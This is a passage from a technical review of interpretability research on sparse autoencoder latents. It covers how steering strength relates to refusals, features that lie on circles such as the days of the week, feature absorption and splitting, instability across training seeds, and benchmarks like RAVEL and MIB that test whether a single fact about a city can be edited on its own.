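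To choose latents, the researchers looked for those that were active more often on prompts from SALADBench, a set of safety-related requests, than on neutral text. They discarded any that barely changed the model's output when clamped. They then steered with each remaining latent at eight coefficients from 0.25 to 20, and recorded the share $B$ of 100 prompts that the model refused. The coefficient a latent needs is the smallest one that raises refusals by at least 10 percentage points:

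$$\alpha^* = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha) - B(0) \geq 0.10\}$$

The table gives the rank correlation between each measure of crowding and $\alpha^*$, leaving out latents that never reached the threshold. A negative correlation means that more crowded latents tended to need a weaker push.

| Model and dictionary width | Layer | Latents | Nearest neighbour | 50 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
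| Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 | 20 | 88 | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 | 22 | 73 | −0.43 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 | 24 | 54 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 | 20 | 89 | −0.40 | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,384 | 20 | 73 | −0.49 | −0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,384 | 36 | 54 | −0.41 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 | 15 | 300 | −0.27 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 | 23 | 300 | −0.16 | −0.22 |

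The relationship is moderate, as even the strongest correlation, −0.55, accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation in rank. Crowding is also a poor predictor of the coefficient itself. A regression on the geometric measures and a third measure, based on which latents are active together, explained almost none of the variation in held-out data, partly because $\alpha^*$ could take only a few values. A practitioner could use crowding to decide which latents to try first, but would still have to find the coefficient by experiment.

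The pattern disappeared at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, where strong steering made much of the output incoherent. In Qwen3-8B, crowding did not predict the coefficient among the 98 latents that reached the threshold, and the 15 that never reached it tended to be more crowded. The researchers attribute this to how that model's SAE was trained, but they did not test that explanation. Their keyword search also missed about 40 percent of refusals, mainly those without a stock phrase.

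As evidence for their explanation, Khan and colleagues compared each latent's neighbours with an average "refusal direction". The neighbours of easily steered latents had a mean cosine of 0.129 with it, against 0.038 for latents that were hard to steer. The comparison is somewhat circular because the refusal direction was the average of the selected latents' directions. If their explanation is right, a crowded latent is easy to steer because the push moves several features at once, and some of those may have nothing to do with the goal. Khan and colleagues measured only refusals, so it is still unknown whether crowded latents have more off-target effects.

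### Features that need more than one dimension

Latents are sometimes close together because they are pieces of a single feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) argues that some features occupy a plane or a larger space, so no single direction can capture them. Its main example is the days of the week, which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange in order around a circle.

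Any two features together fill a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for when a plane holds just one. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ in either of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent, so that

$$p(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b}) ,$$

as latitude and longitude might be for place names. Or the feature may be a mixture of things that never occur together, such as breeds of dog that each have their own direction. A feature that splits in neither way is irreducible. Real data seldom meet such definitions exactly, so in practice the researchers score how close a feature comes to splitting.

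An SAE tends to break up an irreducible feature. Two latents could span the plane of the weekday circle, but both would have to be active for most days, and the loss penalises every active latent. The SAE can lower its loss by learning many latents that point to different parts of the circle, with only one or a few active at a time. These latents have similar directions, so Engels and colleagues could recover the circle by clustering the dictionary and looking at what each cluster reconstructs.

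The geometry shows why no single direction can isolate a weekday. On an evenly spaced circle, day $k$ has the direction

$$\mathbf{u}_k = \bigl(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)\bigr), \qquad k = 0, \dots, 6,$$

with Monday as day 0. Adding $10\,\mathbf{u}_0$ raises the reading for Monday by 10. It also raises Sunday and Tuesday by 6.2 each, and lowers Thursday and Friday by 9.0. Nor can a fixed vector stand for "one day later". The vector that turns Monday into Tuesday is $\mathbf{u}_1 - \mathbf{u}_0$. Added to Thursday, it gives a point well outside the circle, at an angle between Wednesday and Thursday, when the right answer is Friday. Moving every day forward takes a rotation, so the edit has to depend on where the activation already is.

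Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 and Llama 3 8B 29. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average over all the problems. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a problem about the other day. A plane they found by clustering SAE latents also worked, though slightly less well. So for weekdays, the plane is a better candidate for a steerable unit than any line within it. But because they replaced everything outside the plane, the experiment cannot show whether the edit would leave other knowledge unchanged.

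It is also unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and could not tell whether others were rare, hard to interpret, or not detected by their method.

Even the weekday circle may not be continuous. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B and steered along it in equal steps at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had reported that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift the activation towards the next day, which suggested that positions between days represent times of day. But Gupta and colleagues found that phrases about the weather cause shifts of similar size. When they moved the activation halfway to a neighbouring day, the model's predicted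 hour for an event changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours.

If the days are separate states, we could describe them as seven one-dimensional features that never occur together. These would be simple units, but they would not make editing much easier, because the seven directions would still lie in one plane and pushing along one would still change the others. The steps also mean that doubling a coefficient need not double its effect.

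### One direction with several meanings

Overlap and circular features complicate steering, but they leave intact the idea that a direction has one meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges that idea with two experiments on common language models. Each is aimed at an assumption that Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024:

- **Intensity as scaling:** a longer vector along a feature's direction means more of the feature, or more confidence that it is present.
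- **Composition as addition:** the sum of two features' vectors represents both features together.

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector to steer a model towards four tasks, depending on the vector's coefficient. One task was to write responses with negative sentiment, as judged by another language model. Training used gradient descent, which adjusts the vector step by step to make example responses more likely, with a penalty for disturbing the model's output distribution. The result was one direction $\mathbf{v}$ and four coefficients $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_4$ such that adding $\alpha_i\mathbf{v}$ steers for task $i$ and not for the other three. This breaks intensity as scaling, because a stronger push along $\mathbf{v}$ produces a different behaviour instead of more of the same one.

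This is less mysterious than it sounds, because the layers after the edit are not linear. Write $\text{ReLU}(x)$ for a function that returns $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, and suppose a layer computes

$$b(\alpha) = \text{ReLU}(\alpha - 1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(\alpha - 2) + \text{ReLU}(\alpha - 3) .$$

The result is zero for coefficients up to 1, rises to a peak at 2, and is zero again from 3 onwards. Three neurons are therefore enough to respond only to a push of medium strength. Real MLP layers have thousands of neurons, so a single direction could activate different groups of them depending on its strength. This shows how such a vector is possible, though Hewitt's may work differently.

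In the second experiment, adding $\mathbf{v}_1$ alone steered for one task and adding $\mathbf{v}_2$ alone steered for another, but adding $\mathbf{v}_1 + \mathbf{v}_2$ steered for a third task unrelated to either. The edits therefore did not compose by addition, which should have produced both of the original behaviours. Thresholds could explain this result too, since a neuron may stay inactive when either vector is added alone and become active when both are added.

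Hewitt anticipates the objection that these vectors are unnatural, because gradient descent could adjust every number in them to produce the odd property it was optimizing for. If so, the experiments show nothing about the directions that a model itself uses, which SAEs or contrasting examples might find. Hewitt replies that there is no reason to call vectors from SAEs or contrasting examples more natural. An average of activations is also a strange object in a space with thousands of dimensions, and vectors trained by gradient descent steer better and damage the text less. Hewitt accepts that some definition of naturalness may exclude the counterexamples, but argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should give that definition and show that it excludes them.

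The objection has some force, because the experiments show that such vectors exist but not how common they are among latents or difference vectors. There is also evidence that a vector can steer well without matching anything the model represents. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that large families of vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. The latent for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4 percent of the time. Some of those failures may come from wrong labels, since many of the concepts came from AxBench.

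But researchers have often treated successful steering as evidence that features are directions. If this objection is right and a vector can steer well without being a feature, that evidence is much weaker, including for latents and difference vectors.

Steering strength can also have strange effects with directions from ordinary SAEs, not only with vectors trained by gradient descent. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered with a Gemma 2 2B latent labeled as relating to the model's disclaimers that it is an AI. At a coefficient of −200, the model spoke as a collective "we" instead of giving disclaimers, and the text stayed coherent. A similar latent in Qwen3-1.7B replaced disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher at +500, though only a minority of those samples were fully coherent. The researchers then screened 50 Qwen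 latents and found no other clean case, because coefficients strong enough to change the style had already damaged the text. They also found that suppressing three latents together could ruin recipes that stayed intact when any one of the three was suppressed alone. These effects are milder than Hewitt's, since a disclaimer and a collective voice are both ways for a model to talk about itself.

Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but the experiments show that linearity can't be assumed without checking. An edit that changes only one thing at a coefficient of 5 may change something else at 10, and two edits that are harmless separately may cause harm when combined. A test of isolation therefore has to use the same strength and combination of edits as the intended application.

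## Why the units found depend on the autoencoder

The latents available to test for steering one at a time depend on how the SAE was trained. Its width, the strength of its sparsity penalty and even its random starting weights all affect which latents it learns. The training loss measures only how accurately the SAE reconstructs its input and how few latents are active, and very different sets of latents can do well on both.

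*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to describe a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one. If both reconstruct the activations perfectly, the loss is $2\lambda$ for the smaller dictionary and $\lambda$ for the larger one, so training favours the combinations when the dictionary is large enough to hold them. But someone who wants to change only the colour would do better with the smaller dictionary, because increasing a "blue square" latent also pushes the shape towards a square.

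### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several specific latents in a wide dictionary replace one general latent from a narrower dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this effect using the first letters of words, where the correct answer is known for every token. They compared Gemma Scope latents in Gemma 2 2B with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, one for each letter. In one dictionary of 16,384 latents, they found two latents for words beginning with L, one active on lowercase "l" and the other on uppercase "L".

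This kind of splitting does little harm to interpretation, because both latents are easy to find, but it can leave an edit incomplete. If someone ablates only the lowercase latent, the model keeps its information about words that begin with a capital L. Someone who knows about both latents can edit them together.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. At layer 3, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect words beginning with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.81. But the latent was inactive on "short", a word the model could spell and whose first letter the probe detected. Another latent, active on variants of "short", carried the information. Its cosine with the probe's direction was 0.12, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent usually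 is on S words, so it contributed a similar amount.

To confirm this, the researchers ablated the "short" latent, which reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than ablating any other latent did. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent and repeated the ablation, it had no significant effect.

The loss explains why absorption happens. Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{f}_2$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The second feature never occurs without the first, so the activation for "short" is $\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$. Chanin and colleagues consider two latents with a degree of absorption $\delta$ between 0 and 1. On "short", they have

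$$z_1 = 1 - \delta, \quad z_2 = 1, \qquad \mathbf{d}_1 = \mathbf{f}_1, \quad \mathbf{d}_2 = \mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1 ,$$

and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_1 + (\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1) = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2 .$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the total strength of the latents falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ increases. An SAE that penalises total strength therefore has a lower loss the more it absorbs. If the penalty counts active latents, as in Gemma Scope, the loss falls only at $\delta = 1$, when the general latent becomes inactive and only one latent remains active.

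The table shows what full absorption would do to three edits in this simplified case.

| Edit | Result on another S word | Result on "short" |
|---|---|---|
| None | $\mathbf{f}_1$ | $\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$ |
| Ablate the "starts with S" latent | $0$ | $\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$ |
| Ablate the "short" latent | $\mathbf{f}_1$ | $0$ |
| Clamp the "starts with S" latent to 5 | $5\mathbf{f}_1$ | $6\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$ |

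Trying to remove the general feature misses "short", while trying to remove "short" also removes its first letter. Clamping the general latent affects both words, but by different amounts. The same problem would be more serious for a latent that appeared to track deception but was inactive on a few kinds of it.

In practice, absorption is often partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general feature in a toy model, its latent sometimes stayed weakly active. They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They concluded that adjusting width or sparsity was unlikely to solve the problem.

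### Missing latents and composite latents

A larger SAE might contain only finer versions of the latents in a smaller one. To test this, Leask and colleagues used a method they call stitching. They copied a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already had the information, and the combined SAE counts it twice.

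They applied this to SAEs for GPT-2 Small with 768 to 98,304 latents and found both kinds of latent. Copied latents tended to reduce the error if their cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. For example, the 1,536-latent SAE had a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the closest latents in the 768-latent SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. In total, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close match. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, and a researcher searching it for "make sure" would find no suitable latent to steer.

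Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that they were composites. Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained to rebuild another SAE's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used an average of about four to rebuild each of 49,152 decoder directions. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. If this breakdown is right, turning up the Einstein latent also pushes the model towards Germany and electricity.

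GPT-4o-mini could usually identify a latent from descriptions of its parts, picking the right one from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, and some of the unexplained variance may be specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE is also an SAE itself, so the parts it finds depend on its own width and sparsity. The experiment shows that latents can be broken down into interpretable parts, but it does not show that the model lacks a separate unit for Einstein.

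### Same data, different latents

Even SAEs with the same design and training data can learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

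Only 42 percent of latents were shared between two SAEs trained with different random seeds on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as more seeds were added. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35 percent of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. Many of these latents had clear interpretations, so the latents from a single training run probably leave out concepts that would appear in another.

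Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss having many local minima, so the result of training depends on the starting point. They also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so similarities between those SAEs may partly reflect the shared seed.

More training data makes SAE dictionaries more alike. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, only 2 percent of latents closely matched the reference, and after 50 million, 29 percent did. Yet the SAEs trained on less data were already close to the reference in reconstruction and on several standard tests. Two SAEs can therefore perform similarly well while containing different units. The paper also proves that SAEs trained on different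 amounts of data will eventually agree, but the proof assumes that the loss has a single best dictionary and that training finds it.

The disagreement may be less serious than it appears from these percentages. Gerasimov and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. These latents also cluster in small subspaces that recur across seeds. For example, two SAEs might describe the same plane using different pairs of directions. The plane would then be a stable unit even though the latents within it would not be.

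### The Atomic Interpretable Unit framework

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that researchers have been scoring dictionaries without first saying what a good one would be. Their answer is a set of atomic interpretable units. A unit is atomic if an explanation assigns responsibility to it directly, without breaking it down further. Ideally, each unit represents one concept and each concept has one unit. They derive five requirements:

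- **Non-redundancy:** no two latents represent the same concept.
- **Completeness:** every relevant concept has a latent.
- **Monosemanticity:** no latent mixes unrelated concepts.
- **No dead units:** every latent is active on some inputs.
- **Sparsity:** only a few latents are active on any one input.

The framework lets the researcher choose the level of detail, so it does not settle whether "starts with L" should be one unit or two. It is also a standard for explaining a model, and Zhang and Wang say that meeting its requirements would not guarantee that a latent is useful for intervention.

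They suspected that averages over a whole dictionary hide problems in the latents that do most of the work. They therefore ranked latents by dominance, meaning a latent's average share of the total activation:

$$\rho_j(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{z_j(\mathbf{h})}{\sum_i z_i(\mathbf{h})}$$

To measure monosemanticity, Zhang and Wang had a language model describe each sampled latent from passages that activated it strongly. A language model acting as judge then used only that description to rank three new passages by how strongly they activated the latent. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge ranked the passages correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 percent for the rest. Zhang and Wang describe the lower rate for dominant latents as hidden polysemanticity, but the difference is small, and it was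 not significant for SAEs that use JumpReLU, the design in Gemma Scope.

The evidence of redundancy is stronger. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average active latent. Some pairs were cases of what they call feature sharding, where latents are active in different contexts but write almost the same direction.

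In an SAE with about 65,000 latents for Pythia-160M, for example, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in the sample, and only 7 times together, but their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction where neither latent was already active raised the model's score for the word "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. Either latent could therefore be used to add this effect, but ablating one would not stop the other from producing it in its own contexts.

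### Tests with known features and random parts

Because a real model's features are unknown, researchers sometimes test SAEs on artificial activations built from features they chose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as features, and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of latents and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67 percent of the variance.

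The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as in real text. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, even though reconstructions explained about 71 percent of the variance. The test may be harder than the real problem, because nobody knows whether language models have 32 features per dimension. But it shows that good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right units, especially for rare concepts.

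On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with partly random ones. In some, they froze the encoder or decoder at its random starting weights. In a milder version, called soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or higher. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single latents could identify concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of changing one fact about something while preserving others.

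The editing result is only weak evidence against SAEs, because it came from the soft-frozen version, in which the decoder directions can still change a lot. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, as the limit requires, and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B have a cosine of about 0.02. With the decoder completely frozen, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learned directions did help. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current tests and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

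In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), the question is whether a latent that points in the right direction also has the right effect. Bal trained a tiny network to store 32 features in 8 dimensions, of which it kept 22. Bal then trained two SAEs on its activations, a good one with 4 active latents per input and a deliberately degraded one with 13. For each of the 22 features, Bal presented the feature alone and ablated the latent with the closest decoder direction. The ablation specificity compares the intended effect with the side effects:

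$$S_i = \frac{\text{average drop in the output for feature } i}{\text{average absolute change in the outputs for the other features}}$$

The median was 168.8 for the good SAE and exactly 0 for the degraded one, where 17 of the 22 matched latents were never active when their feature was present. In a more tightly controlled rerun, the medians were 133.8 and 68.3, so the zero was not a stable result, though the good SAE did better both times. Bal also overstates the failure in the abstract, writing that up to 77 percent of the features that met the usual standard for a match, a cosine of at least 0.90, were inert. The 77 percent is 17 out of all 22, and the detailed results mention only one of the 17 as meeting the standard.

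In the rerun, two features matched latents in the good SAE with cosines above 0.999, but those latents were never active for them. The network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. Because a latent cannot have negative strength, it was active for only one feature of the pair. The other feature seemed to match perfectly only because Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, as is common. Ablating the latent did not affect that other feature, but steering with a negative coefficient produced it very selectively, with specificities of 310 and 203 in the two cases. So a latent can be useless for detecting or removing a feature and still be good for adding it.

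Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small. Only 7 of 83 concepts had a matching latent, even with the cosine threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those 7 latents was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

### Whether a dictionary needs to be unique

The best evidence that SAEs find stable units comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. It starts with a theorem, which assumes that every activation is an exact sum of a few directions from a fixed list, and that the features occur in every combination and in varying proportions. Under these assumptions, no other well-behaved dictionary can rebuild the activations with fewer active directions per input, and one with fewer directions in total would need at least twice as many active on some inputs. The "blue square" latent can replace separate latents for colour and shape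 only if the two always occur in the same proportions, which the theorem's assumptions exclude.

The paper also tests the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. About 70 percent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different text collections shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions.

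Even splitting was partly reversible. As the dictionary grew, the best latent for words beginning with "a" first got worse at detecting them, then improved again at the largest widths. The dip disappeared when the narrower SAEs were allowed as many active latents per input as the widest ones. This is more hopeful than Chanin and colleagues' conclusion, but they measured absorption in Gemma Scope dictionaries of at most about 65,000 latents, and in a model that generates text.

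The theory is less useful for steering when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". It predicts that a large SAE will learn to detect when each feature is present, but the decoder direction for the specific feature may still have some of the general feature's direction subtracted from it. Steering with that direction would suppress the general feature.

Many researchers reply that a dictionary does not have to be unique to be useful. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. A broad latent may be better for making a model refuse more often in general, and a narrow one for making it refuse a particular kind of request. This is a good argument when the goal is steering, because researchers can measure an edit's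 effect whether or not the latent matches a true feature.

But the results of such a test apply only to the latent tested. Another SAE for the same model may have no equivalent latent, and Bal advises repeating the tests whenever someone retrains an SAE. If no latent in one SAE can steer a concept alone, another SAE might still contain one that can.

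## Testing whether one fact can be changed alone

Facts about cities allow a direct test of whether one fact can be changed alone, because researchers know the right answer both for the fact they want to change and for the facts that should stay the same. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built such a test, *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models), which covers five kinds of entity, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs. It lists the country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude for each of 3,552 cities.

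### Moving Paris to Japan

The test copies part of one activation into another, which researchers call an interchange intervention. To change only the country of Paris, a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and save the activation at the last token of the city's name, at one layer.
2. Run the model on a prompt about Paris. At the same layer, at the last token of "Paris", replace the part of the activation that is supposed to hold the country with the same part of Tokyo's activation.
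3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the model's answer.

If that part holds the country and nothing else, the model should complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan". It should still answer French when asked about the language of Paris, and Europe when asked about the continent. The model produces the copied values for a real city, so this edit is gentler than clamping a latent to ten times its natural maximum.

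Call Paris the base and Tokyo the source. For an attribute $A$, such as the country, and the set $\mathcal{B}$ of all the other attributes, the scores are

$$\text{Cause}(A) = \Pr\bigl[\text{answer} = A_{\text{source}} \mid \text{prompt asks for } A\bigr]$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|} \sum_{B \in \mathcal{B}} \Pr\bigl[\text{answer} = B_{\text{base}} \mid \text{prompt asks for } B\bigr]$$

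$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\bigr] .$$

An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because it preserves every fact and changes none. Copying the whole activation scores little higher, because it transfers Tokyo's language and continent along with its country. The scores below should therefore be judged by how far they exceed 0.5, though this baseline rises slightly because two cities can share a continent.

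It is arguably unreasonable to expect a model to change a city's country without changing its continent. A city in Japan is in Asia, so changing both would be more consistent. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may not be separable in a given model, and treat that as a finding about how the model stores knowledge. In Llama 2 7B, they could separate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. All five of the supervised methods they tried did poorly on those last two pairs, which suggests that the cause is the model rather than any one method.

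### Learning which part to swap

An SAE has thousands of latents, and trying every subset of them is impossible. Differential binary masking learns the subset by gradient descent instead. It gives each latent $j$ an adjustable number $m_j$ and mixes the two cities' latents:

$$z'_j = \bigl(1 - \sigma(m_j/T)\bigr)\, z_j^{\text{base}} + \sigma(m_j/T)\, z_j^{\text{source}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At first, a latent can take a value between its Paris and Tokyo values, so small changes to $m_j$ have small effects on the answer and training can follow the gradient. Training adjusts the mask to make the desired answer more likely while gradually lowering the temperature $T$. Lowering $T$ pushes every $\sigma(m_j/T)$ towards 0 or 1, until each latent either keeps its Paris value or takes its Tokyo value.

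If the training examples only ask for the country, the mask can succeed even if it swaps far too much. Huang and colleagues therefore added a multi-task version, which includes examples that ask for another attribute and for which the correct answer is the unchanged one.

The same procedure can also be applied to the raw coordinates of the residual stream. In studies of this kind, "neurons" means these coordinates, not the units inside an MLP layer. If swapping latents isolates facts no better than swapping raw coordinates, the SAE has not helped with this task.

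Distributed alignment search (DAS) doesn't choose from existing units at all. It learns $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{Q}$, and swaps whatever lies in the subspace they span:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} + \mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^{\top}\bigl(\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}\bigr)$$

Because training shapes the directions for this exact task, researchers use DAS to estimate how well a good set of linear units could do.

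In Llama 2 7B, multi-task DAS scored 60.1 percent on entities it had not seen in training and 65.6 percent on new prompts about familiar ones. A multi-task mask over neurons scored 53.7 and 53.9 percent. The SAE scored 48.6 and 46.8 percent, slightly worse than leaving the model unchanged. The SAE was at a disadvantage, however, because Huang and colleagues trained it themselves on a fairly small set of sentences and chose its latents with a linear classifier. Such a classifier finds latents that carry information about an attribute, whether or not the model uses them.

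### Four autoencoders for GPT-2

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) removed some of those disadvantages in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They used four published SAEs and selected latents with a learned mask. They also kept the task easy by using only two attributes, country and continent, and 40 cities that had single-token names and that GPT-2 small could place correctly. The table gives percentages for layer 1.

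| Units swapped | Country changed | Continent kept | Score | Continent changed | Country kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 | 99 | 96 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 48 | 97 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 49 | 97 | 73 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end with later layers | 86 | 33 | 59 | 32 | 82 | 57 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 84 | 24 | 54 | 24 | 81 | 52 |
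| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 37 | 52 | 45 |

Only the OpenAI SAE matched the neurons, and all the SAEs scored far below DAS, which stayed at around 95 percent through the first seven layers. Some subspaces of GPT-2's residual stream therefore separate the two facts, but these SAEs lacked latents that span those subspaces.

Matching the neurons was also less impressive than a score of 73 suggests. The neuron mask for the country swapped 89 percent of all coordinates and the one for the continent swapped 12 percent, which is close to the trivial edits of swapping everything and swapping nothing. The continent came out right about half the time, and in most of those cases both cities were probably on the same continent. The OpenAI SAE shows nearly the same pattern, with about 70 percent of the active latents swapped for the country and about 30 percent for the continent.

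Poor reconstruction explains some of the failures. When Chaudhary and Geiger passed activations through the Bloom SAE without swapping anything, GPT-2 kept only about half of its knowledge of the cities, compared with 95 percent for the OpenAI SAE. The two Apollo SAEs were trained end to end, so their loss also rewarded preserving the model's final output. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that SAEs trained this way also get notably lower RAVEL scores than ordinary ones on a newer benchmark, so the Apollo SAEs' weakness here may come from the training method rather than from SAEs in general.

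Even the successful DAS subspaces spanned far more than one dimension. In GPT-2, the country subspace at layer 1 took up 76 percent of the model's 768 dimensions. In Llama 2 7B, multi-task DAS used about 4 percent of 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 160.

### Newer models and benchmarks

Larger models and better SAEs have not reversed the GPT-2 results. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran the city test on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, using SAEs from Gemma Scope and a similar collection, Llama Scope. Half of the prompts ask about the attribute being changed, so a method that changes nothing again scores about 50 percent. These are the scores at each method's best layer.

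| Units swapped | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| SAE latents | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

SAE latents scored one point higher than neurons in two columns and lower in the other four. For the country in Gemma, they did no better than swapping the whole activation. DAS's lead over neurons is also much smaller here than in GPT-2. It is only two points for the country in Gemma, so a supervised subspace doesn't isolate that fact well either.

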